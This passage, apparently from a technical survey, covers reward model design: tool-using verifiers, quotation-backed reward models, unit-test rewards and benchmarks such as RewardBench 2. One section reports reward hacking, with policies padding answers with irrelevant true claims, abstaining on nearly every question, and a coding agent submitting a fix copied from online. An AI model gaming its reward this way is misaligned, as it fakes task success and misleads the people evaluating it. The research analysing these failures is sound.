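Best-of-n selection is easier when each response has its own score than when responses must be compared, and a judge that writes text can still provide a score. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check solutions to maths problems and used the probability of the word "True" at the end of its check as the score. The model checks each solution twice, first working forward through the steps and then backward from the answer to see whether it meets the problem's conditions. It can run Python during both checks. The model learned from 15,000 example checks and then by reinforcement learning on 50,000 more samples.

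When choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, the tool-using reward model picked a correct one 79.0% of the time. Zhang and colleagues emphasise its 25.2-point lead over a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. Their starting model already reached 72.4% by reasoning in text, so the new method added 6.6 points. Tools account for only some of this gain, since they report that a version without Python also clearly beat the starting model.

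The two checks together took an average of 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds per solution, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the starting model. They included only 1.6 tool calls on average, so most of the tokens and time went into writing the checks. Choosing among 128 solutions this way requires generating about 1.07 million tokens per problem, whereas a scalar model reads each solution once and generates no tokens.

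A reasoning judge can use tools without becoming slower. Xu and colleagues found TIR-Judge more efficient than text-only reasoning judges because they had selected training examples with short reasoning and few tool calls. But a judge that reasons and calls tools must write its reasoning one token at a time and wait for each tool to finish, so it remains much slower than a scalar head.

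## RewardAgent and scores combined with external checks

Themis and later tool-using judges select what to check. A simpler approach keeps an ordinary scalar reward model and runs the checks outside it. Developers can add evidence to the model's input, or combine the results of separate checks with its score. For computer programs, test results can replace the score.

### WebGPT's references

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The policy writes commands to search, follow links and quote passages, then composes an answer from those passages. Labelers compared pairs of answers, each shown with its quotations. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than judging whether an arbitrary claim is true.

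The reward model is a standard scalar model, except that its input contains the question, the answer and the quotations given as evidence. Nakano and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 comparisons, treating a tie as a 50% chance that each answer is preferred.

People preferred the best of 64 answers, chosen with a 175-billion-parameter reward model, to a single answer from the same policy 68% of the time. The rate was 58% for reinforcement learning against the reward model. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers 56% of the time to answers from the people who had demonstrated how to use the browser.

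On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, 75% of the answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. One false answer, that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought", relied on a poor source. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards a policy for picking quotations that labelers will find convincing, even if those quotations misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

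### GopherCite and quotations that support false claims

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system built at DeepMind. Its 280-billion-parameter policy reads search results and writes an answer followed by one quotation, which the software forces to match the source word for word. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred.

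GopherCite's reward model has 7 billion parameters and takes the question, the answer and the quotation as input. Its input excludes the rest of the source because the raters didn't see it either. Its loss is the average of two terms, one for predicting which answer raters preferred and one for predicting whether an answer was both plausible and supported.

The table shows how often raters judged answers both plausible and supported. "Supervised" means the policy was trained only to imitate highly rated answers.

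| Policy and selection | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The last row uses 64 answers for the factual questions and 16 for the explanations. Each test had only about 120 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

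GopherCite can also reply "I don't know" when the best answer scores below a fixed threshold. Declining 30% of the questions raised the share of good answers to over 90% on factual questions and over 80% on explanations. A single threshold worked even though the Bradley-Terry loss alone does not make scores comparable between prompts. The second loss term may help, since it trains the same transformer to make an absolute judgement.

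An answer supported by a quotation can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Requiring a quotation makes such errors more likely, because few web pages state that Red Bull does not give people wings. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's TruthfulQA answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

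The main experiments in the two studies show that a scalar reward model can use evidence well. They do not include a reward model trained without the quotations, so they do not show how much the evidence improves the model's accuracy.

### Evidence the policy does not choose

In WebGPT and GopherCite, the policy selects the evidence that the reward model uses to judge its answers. Later systems supply the evidence separately. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains reward models to score answers to legal questions using retrieved documents, some of them irrelevant. If the documents don't settle the question, the preferred response may be to abstain.

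*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) retrieves documents similar to the question and the policy's response, and a language model checks whether they contradict the response. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. A response with nine true claims and one contradicted claim therefore gets 0. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares this binary reward with a continuous reward based on the share of claims that the evidence supports, which would give the same response 0.9 before any bonuses for detail and relevance.

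Poor retrieval makes the reward based on the contradiction check too lenient, because a false claim passes if no document mentions it. The continuous reward becomes too strict, since it counts true claims as unsupported when the documents don't mention them.

### RewardAgent's checks

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, combine a scalar score with two kinds of check in a system called RewardAgent. The score comes from ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that merges predictions about several qualities into one number. A language model, either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3 8B, does most of the other work:

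1. **Router:** it reads the prompt and decides whether to check facts, constraints, both or neither.
2. **Fact check:** it finds a key factual contradiction between two responses, writes a search query, gathers evidence and scores both responses for accuracy.
3. **Constraint check:** it lists requirements such as a word limit, writes a short Python program to test each one and runs the programs on the response. If a program crashes, it gets the error message and tries again.

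Checking only the differences between two responses takes far fewer searches than checking every claim, but it misses errors the responses share. Missing these errors does no harm when choosing between the responses, but it makes the result a poor measure of how accurate either one is.

The final reward is

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y)

where r_RM is ArmoRM's score, a_i is the result of check i, and the sum covers the checks that the router picked. The constraint check's result is the share of constraints that the response satisfies. Peng and colleagues set λ and every w_i to 1.

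Suppose a prompt asks for a description of the water cycle in under 80 words without commas. Response A is detailed and has no commas, but runs to 120 words. Response B satisfies both constraints. With made-up scalar scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the rewards are

A: 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4

B: 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6

The scalar model scores A higher, but the check reverses the result. If the prompt had five constraints and A broke only the word limit, its constraint score would be 0.8 and its reward 1.7, so A would win. The more constraints a prompt has, the less each violation lowers the reward.

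Even with equal weights, the part of the sum that varies most has the largest effect. Peng and colleagues describe the fact check's score as 0 or 1, but the scale in their printed prompt runs from 1 to 10. Without rescaling, a score from 1 to 10 would usually overwhelm both of the other parts.

### Other ways to combine checks

A gate prevents a high score from making up for a failed check. *Anchor* (2026) uses one to grade agents that work in business software. With c for the percentage of constraints passed, o for the quality of the solution and h for tidiness, all out of 100, the reward is

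R = 0.25c if any constraint fails

R = 0.25c + 0.60o + 0.15h if all constraints pass

Certain serious failures set the reward R to 0. An agent that passes nine of ten constraints gets 22.5 points however good its solution is otherwise, while one that passes all ten gets at least 25. A gate needs reliable checks, because one false alarm can remove three-quarters or more of a good solution's reward.

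The best rule for combining scores can also depend on their use. Zhang and colleagues' AgentV-RL checks maths solutions forwards and backwards. It averages the two scores to rank solutions, but accepts a solution without revision only if it passes both checks. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaces the single score with a record of claims, checks and evidence, and allows the verifier to abstain.

### RewardAgent's results

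Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on the chat part of RM-Bench, the knowledge part of JudgeBench, and IFBench, a set of 444 pairs they built. In the hard version of RM-Bench, the wrong response has the more attractive style. In the hard part of IFBench, the rejected response breaks only one constraint.

| Judge | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | IFBench, hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
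| ArmoRM | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5 | 15.0 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7 | 50.1 | 74.4 | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 63.2 |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 78.0 | 72.5 |
| The same, with Google search | 84.2 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 76.1 | 70.3 |

RewardAgent does much better than either of its components, although the tests favor it because they focus on facts and constraints. To see whether the gain came simply from adding a second score, the researchers replaced both checks with a single score from GPT-4o mini. Accuracy fell from 73.1% to 55.4% on RM-Bench and from 75.5% to 58.8% on IFBench, so the structure of the checks matters.

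By default, RewardAgent's fact check uses what the language model itself recalls as evidence, so retrieval does not explain the gain in factual accuracy. Using Google instead lowered JudgeBench accuracy by 7.5 points, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained irrelevant material. The fact check may help mainly because it compares the two responses together and focuses on a point where they disagree, which is the advantage claimed for pairwise models.

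The router also makes mistakes. Always running the appropriate check for each benchmark raised JudgeBench accuracy from 68.2% to 70.1% with GPT-4o mini and from 52.9% to 73.1% with Llama 3 8B. Most of Llama 3 8B's weakness on JudgeBench therefore came from choosing the wrong checks.

For best-of-n, the researchers sampled 32 responses per prompt from Llama 3 8B and from GPT-4o. RewardAgent selected better responses than ArmoRM on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and on two tests of instruction following, IFEval and CELLO. Always running the appropriate check improved the results further. The researchers do not explain how they used a fact check designed for two responses to rank 32 responses.

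The Llama version of RewardAgent also selected DPO training pairs for Zephyr-7B. The responses came either from Zephyr-7B itself, which generated eight for each of 20,000 prompts, or from the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Training pairs | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| Policy's responses, ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
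| Policy's responses, RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |
| UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, RewardAgent | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |

With the policy's own responses, RewardAgent's pairs gave better results than ArmoRM's on every test and avoided the drop in TriviaQA accuracy that ArmoRM's pairs caused. But with UltraFeedback, RewardAgent's pairs did worse than ArmoRM's on three of the five tests.

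### Unit tests as a reward

A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write many such tests for a problem, run every candidate solution on all of them, and pick the solution that passes the most. If r_ij is 1 when solution i passes test j and 0 when it fails, the reward of solution i is

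R_i = Σ_j r_ij

The language model can get the expected outputs wrong. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. Solution A is correct, while solution B doesn't remove duplicates.

| Input | Expected output | Is the test right? | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| 5, 5, 4 | 4 | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| 6, 2, 9 | 9 | No | Fail | Fail |
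| 5, 5, 4 | 5 | No | Fail | Pass |

The third test doesn't affect the comparison, because both solutions fail it. The fourth contains the same mistake as B, so B gains a point and ties A at 2–2. More tests would favour A if the test writer handles duplicates correctly more often than not.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that counting passes usually works because wrong tests rarely favour wrong solutions. The count can fail when the tests are inaccurate, the problem is ambiguous or the output has only two possible values. If the answer must be yes or no, every wrong test expects the output that a wrong solution gives.

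Ma and colleagues trained CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes tests, on tests that accept a known correct solution and reject wrong ones. They used it to choose among 100 solutions generated by Llama 3 8B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method of choosing | HumanEval Plus | MBPP Plus | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.6 | 49.2 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM's score | 62.2 | 48.4 | 13.1 |
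| Tests from CodeRM-8B | 72.0 | 66.7 | 15.2 |

ArmoRM is a general-purpose model, so a scalar model trained on code might do better. On HumanEval Plus and MBPP Plus, the tests helped stronger policies less than they helped Llama 3 8B. For example, they raised GPT-4o mini from 83.0% to 86.4% on HumanEval Plus. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o mini gained the most, from 34.8% to 39.2%.

CodeRM-8B distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with 69.6% accuracy using one test and 80.5% using 100. The extra tests reduced the share of correct solutions it rejected from 38.6% to 22.7%, but raised the share of incorrect solutions it accepted from 11.2% to 16.5%. In one experiment, performance fell as the number of candidate solutions grew, and Cobbe and colleagues had found the same with their verifier.

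### Training on faulty tests

If a test rejects correct programs during training, the policy learns to avoid them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes tests that require the exact wording of an error message that isn't in the task description. If every reasonable solution fails such a test, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing. If some solutions match the wording by chance, the policy learns to favour an arbitrary detail. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found generated tests with inputs that the task does not allow, and others with inputs so large that most correct programs ran out of time.

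Tests that accept incorrect programs have the opposite effect, but studies have found different amounts of harm. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) mixed problems with faulty tests into the training data and found that both kinds of error could make training settle early on a poor policy or collapse completely. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with either the original tests for a set of Python problems or a much larger suite. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the researchers detected no corresponding effect on performance on held-out problems.

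Developers can look for weak tests by running them on programs with known bugs. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) records which faulty programs each test rejects, then keeps a set of tests that together catch different errors.

### The time that checks take

Peng and colleagues report no timings for RewardAgent, so the table roughly estimates the work from its steps. It covers judging 32 responses to one prompt, assuming three constraints, 20 factual claims per response and one search per claim. The fact check uses a knockout tournament and reads each pair once.

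| Method | Calls that generate text | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 0 | 32 forward passes |
| Constraint programs | 4 | 96 program runs |
| Fact check on differences | 124 | – |
| Check of every claim | At least 640 | 640 searches |
| 100 unit tests | 100 | 3,200 program runs |

The constraint programs take little compute because they depend only on the prompt, so the system can write them once and run them on every response. The fact check takes four calls for each of 31 pairs, with a search replacing one of the four when it uses Google. Comparing all 496 pairs would take 1,984 calls. Many calls can run in parallel, but the four steps of each fact check must run in order. A full reasoning trace like AgentV-RL's can take even longer.

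### How policies exploit a check

External checks can be exploited too, because a policy needs only to satisfy what they measure. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five methods of training policies to be more accurate. One of them, FactGRPO, includes the reward term

S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims in the response and S the number that the evidence supports. A response with eight claims, four of them supported, gets 4/9 ≈ 0.44. Adding eight true claims about something else raises this to 12/17 ≈ 0.71, even though the response is no more accurate about the question.

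Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies written by the policy trained with FactGRPO. Adding a judge's relevance score to the reward did not noticeably change the results, although they trained for only a tenth of the published number of steps. Common measures of factual accuracy also give credit for irrelevant claims. Removing these claims lowered the measured accuracy of every policy that wrote long answers by 4 to 15 points.

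Rewards for abstaining create a different loophole. Another of the five methods, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. A policy that is right with probability p averages 3p − 1 points per answer, so it scores higher by declining whenever p is below two-thirds. In some of the reproductions, the policy ended up declining almost every question. Runs with a lower learning rate and an initial stage of supervised training avoided this.

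In a common test, none of the five training methods significantly improved on the untrained model, with two exceptions on long answers. Changing either the source of evidence or the judge affected the scores more than any training method did, so a policy's apparent gain in accuracy can depend on which search engine is used to check it.

Coding agents can exploit tests more directly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds the official fix for a bug online and submits it. The program is correct and the tests work as intended, but the reward reinforces looking up answers instead of solving the problem. Cutting off the agent's access to the published fix would prevent this, but better tests would not.

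## Benchmarks and policy training as tests of reward model design

Most of the evidence for these designs is accuracy on labelled pairs, but developers build reward models to choose responses or train policies. To test whether accuracy predicts success in those uses, several groups have scored reward models on a benchmark and then used the same models for best-of-n selection or policy training. Nearly all the models they tested score one response at a time, so the results are better evidence about accuracy as a measure than about pairwise or vector designs.

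### RewardBench 2

The first RewardBench reused prompts from tests that developers also run on finished policies. If a benchmark shares prompts with the tests whose results it is meant to predict, a correlation between their scores proves little. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, and checked that no prompts overlapped with twenty widely used tests.

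| Category | Prompts | What makes a response correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It satisfies an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | It reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | It handles a risky request properly, usually by refusing |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked and not a slightly different one |
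| Ties | 102 | It is one of several valid answers, such as any colour of the rainbow |

Outside the Ties category, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. According to the leaderboard's page on Hugging Face, a model gets credit only if it scores the correct response above all three others. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two responses.

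RewardBench 2 requires the correct response to beat three others, which explains part of the 20-point drop from RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% on RewardBench and 75.8% on RewardBench 2. A model that is right on 93.8% of pairs would win three independent comparisons 0.938³ ≈ 82.5% of the time. The actual comparisons are not independent because they share the same correct response, which should raise the success rate. The format therefore accounts for at most about 11 of the 18 points, and harder material accounts for the rest.

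Some developers may also have tuned their models to the first version of RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions agreed more closely for 120 reward models they trained themselves than for other developers' models. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Skywork model did well on RewardBench but poorly on RM-Bench, which is a similar sign of overfitting.

### How models that compare responses take part

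A scalar reward model scores four responses in four passes and picks the one with the highest score. The Ties category suits it even better, because the grading uses the size of the scores. Every valid answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest valid score and the highest wrong score should exceed the gap between the highest and lowest valid scores. Suppose a model scores "red" 2.0, "green" 1.6 and "brown" 0.9 as colours of the rainbow. Green beats brown by 0.7, which is more than the 0.4 between red and green, so the model gets full credit. If brown scored 1.4, the ranking would still be right, but the model would lose part of the credit.

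A pairwise model produces no individual scores to submit. It can find the best of four responses with a knockout of three comparisons, or by comparing all six pairs, which takes 12 passes if each pair is judged in both orders. For the Ties category, a developer could fit scores to the verdicts, as Wu and colleagues do for coding agents. Despite the extra work, the model gets no credit for representing cyclic preferences, because the labels only mark one response as better than the other three.

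Judges that write text can read all four responses at once. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles the four responses, puts them in a single prompt and averages three runs, but leaves out the Ties category because it doesn't fit this method. Malik and colleagues tested each prompted language model in two ways, asking it either to choose among the four responses or to rate each one from 1 to 10. They published the better result, which gives these judges a small advantage over scalar models. The separate ratings often tied, and a tie for first place earned partial credit. When a benchmark has only two responses per prompt, researchers can run both orders and average the results, as *LegalRewardBench* (2026) does for generative judges.

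### The same reward models in best-of-n and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The model generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of maths, code, knowledge and instruction following, and each of 113 reward models selected one. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. The wide variation in the reward models' quality probably raised this figure, as did the use of a fairly weak policy, which the researchers chose because stronger ones gave mostly correct responses and left less to choose between.

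They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The table shows a selection. "Tulu data" contains 270,000 comparison pairs and "Skywork data" contains 80,000. The last two columns average different tests, so their scores aren't comparable.

| Reward model's starting network | Training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
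| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu data, one epoch | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu data, three epochs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu data, labels flipped | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork data | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The policy averaged 54.1 before training. Nine of the reward models came from the same model lineage as the policy and were trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. They scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2, and all nine raised the policy's average to between 59.5 and 60.7. There was no sign that the more accurate ones trained better policies, and the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result within this group was about −0.26. The benchmark did identify very poor reward models, including one that scored 6.1 and lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

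The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 for best-of-n, but it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. It started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a pretrained network with the policy but was fine-tuned differently. Two other reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did little better, at 55.8 and 56.4. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. Models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, also performed worse.

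Malik and colleagues do not establish why lineage matters, but they found that reward models slightly favour text from their own starting network, which might pull a policy towards a style it can't easily produce. All three mismatched reward models used the same alternative starting network, so the size of the effect with other starting networks is unknown. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to the policy's own network, instead of downloading the finished model.

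### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared nine popular reward models by asking people to judge policies trained with them. All nine models score responses separately. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model's scores were used to build training pairs. The chosen response was the one with the highest reward, and the rejected response came from a randomly selected rank, which was the same for every reward model. They then trained one policy on each reward model's pairs, using DPO with identical settings.

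Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on these policies and three untrained ones. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to convert the votes to Arena Scores. The table also lists each reward model's accuracy at distinguishing correct from incorrect responses to problems with verifiable answers.

| Reward model | Policy's Arena Score | Reward model's accuracy on verifiable problems |
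|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61% |
| No further training | 1178 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61% |

The best policy scored 38 points above the untrained one, with confidence intervals of about 9 points either way. On the usual Elo scale, a 38-point lead means that people would prefer the best policy about 55% of the time. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had both led RewardBench, but neither improved the policy. Across the nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results of policy training.

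Size did not determine the outcome either, since the smaller InternLM2 model produced a better policy than the larger one. InternLM2 is unrelated to Llama, so a reward model from another family can still select good training pairs for DPO. The problem that Malik and colleagues found with mismatched lineages may therefore be specific to PPO, where the policy keeps generating new responses and can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates.

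Frick and colleagues used these results to choose the measures for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It has 16,038 human votes on responses from 20 language models and 2,555 verifiable problems with 32 responses each.

Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena Scores best. The researchers also used the votes to test whether each reward model ranked the 20 language models in the same order as people did, but the results of this test had almost no relation to the Arena Scores. A reward model could learn that one chatbot usually beats another from differences in style or general ability. Choosing DPO pairs requires finer distinctions, because all 16 responses come from the same policy.

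On the verifiable problems, average accuracy over all five tests and the area under the ROC curve were both good predictors. The latter is the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one. Mathematics was the best single test. Measures from best-of-n curves, such as the best result at any n up to 32, were weaker predictors. Frick and colleagues think these measures could still matter for reinforcement learning, which carries a higher risk of over-optimisation than DPO.

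A reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt correlated more strongly with Arena Scores, at 0.80, than its average accuracy did. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

With only nine reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Frick and colleagues examined dozens of combinations of measure and category, so the highest correlations are probably overestimates. PPE would not have revealed the lineage problem either, because the three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 63.2 to 63.5 on its human votes, level with the best of the reward models that trained good policies.

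Doubts about accuracy on a fixed dataset go back at least to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), and later studies have proposed other predictors. In counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.700 between its own benchmark and best-of-n results, compared with 0.633 for RewardBench 2. The difference is small, and the study judged responses by their similarity to a counsellor's reply. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark correlates much more strongly than others with both best-of-n and PPO results. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models whose accuracies on one dataset all fell between 73% and 76%. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.95 for a score that also checked the models' written reasons. Each of the three later studies found that its own new measure predicted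 best, so independent tests would be more convincing.

### When accurate scores barely differ

Even perfect accuracy does not guarantee fast training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of a reward model's scores across the responses that a policy is likely to write:

Var = average of (r(x, y) − r̄)²

Here r̄ is the policy's average score on the prompt. Unlike accuracy, the variance depends on how far apart the scores are.

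Suppose a policy writes responses A, B, C and D a quarter of the time each and almost never writes E, which is gibberish. Two reward models rank all five correctly:

| Response | Wide model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.88 |
| D | −0.60 | 0.84 |
| E | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Both models rank every pair correctly, and both use the whole range from −1 to 1. But the narrow model uses most of that range to separate E from the rest. Across the responses the policy writes, the reward variance is 0.40 for the wide model and 0.004 for the narrow one.

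If the policy has one adjustable logit for each response, the slope of the average reward with respect to response i's logit is π_i · (r_i − r̄), where π_i is the response's probability, r_i is its reward, and r̄ is the average reward. For A, this is 0.25 · 0.80 = 0.20 under the wide model and 0.25 · 0.08 = 0.02 under the narrow one. After one training step with a step size of 1, the wide model raises A's probability from 25% to 30.2% and lowers D's to 20.2%. The narrow model raises A's only to 25.5% and lowers D's only to 24.5%.

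The spread also affects the policy that training approaches. With a KL penalty weight of 0.05, the ideal policy under the wide model produces A more than 99.9% of the time. Under the narrow model, it produces A about 63% of the time and B about 28%, because the penalty outweighs the small gain from dropping B. Best-of-n is unaffected, since it selects A from any group that contains it under either model. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

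For ordinary language models, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 100 therefore makes this minimum about 4.6 times as long. The bound applies to gains in both true quality and the reward model's score. For the simpler kind of policy in the example, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than an almost completely inaccurate one. This requires the inaccurate model to give a high score to at least one good response that the policy already writes sometimes.

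To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of responses. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs written by the policy. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
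|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The experiment used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. Compressed ArmoRM improved true quality much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses alone. The artificial sixth model is partly responsible for the negative sign.

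Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the less accurate reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own score the most, but it didn't improve true quality the most because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the policy.

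Algorithms such as GRPO divide each group's scores by their standard deviation, which would make the example's wide and narrow models equivalent. Razin and colleagues nevertheless report that the implications of their theory hold for GRPO as well as RLOO. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) extends the criticism of accuracy by arguing that scoring errors vary in their effect on training and that some do no harm.

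None of these experiments compares designs, but design can affect the spread of scores. A regression model learns to predict average ratings, so it may give several decent responses nearly the same score. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing scores apart even after the order is right. This would fit NVIDIA's recommendation of Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning, although nobody appears to have tested whether the wider spread is the reason.

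### Which models lead and why

The paper on RewardBench 2 by Malik and colleagues appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, and its table of standings includes models released up to mid-2025. These are the top seven:

| Model | Language-model judge? | Overall | Factuality | Instruction following | Maths | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
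| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 |
| LMUnit-Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 80.5 | 84.6 | 48.8 | 71.6 | 90.6 |
| PGRM | No | 80.0 | 79.4 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | No | 78.4 | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 77.7 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 80.9 |

Leaderboard rankings change quickly. The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025) placed Gemini 2.5 Flash among the leaders when the benchmark launched in June 2025. Google and other companies have since released much stronger models, which would probably do better as judges. Stanford's AIMS database has results for 188 models on RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, and lists it as not yet saturated. It lists the first RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, as saturated.

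An 8-billion-parameter scalar model leads the table, ahead of judges many times its size. The two Gemini models, which can reason in text before answering, are well ahead in maths. None of the 21 models in the full table appears to be a trained A-or-B model like the one in *RLHF Workflow*, or a preference embedding model. Their absence is weak evidence about their quality, since these designs are less common and the A-or-B kind doesn't fit the format well.

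Scores vary widely even among scalar models, so much of the ranking has nothing to do with design. Each row below changes mainly one factor:

| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
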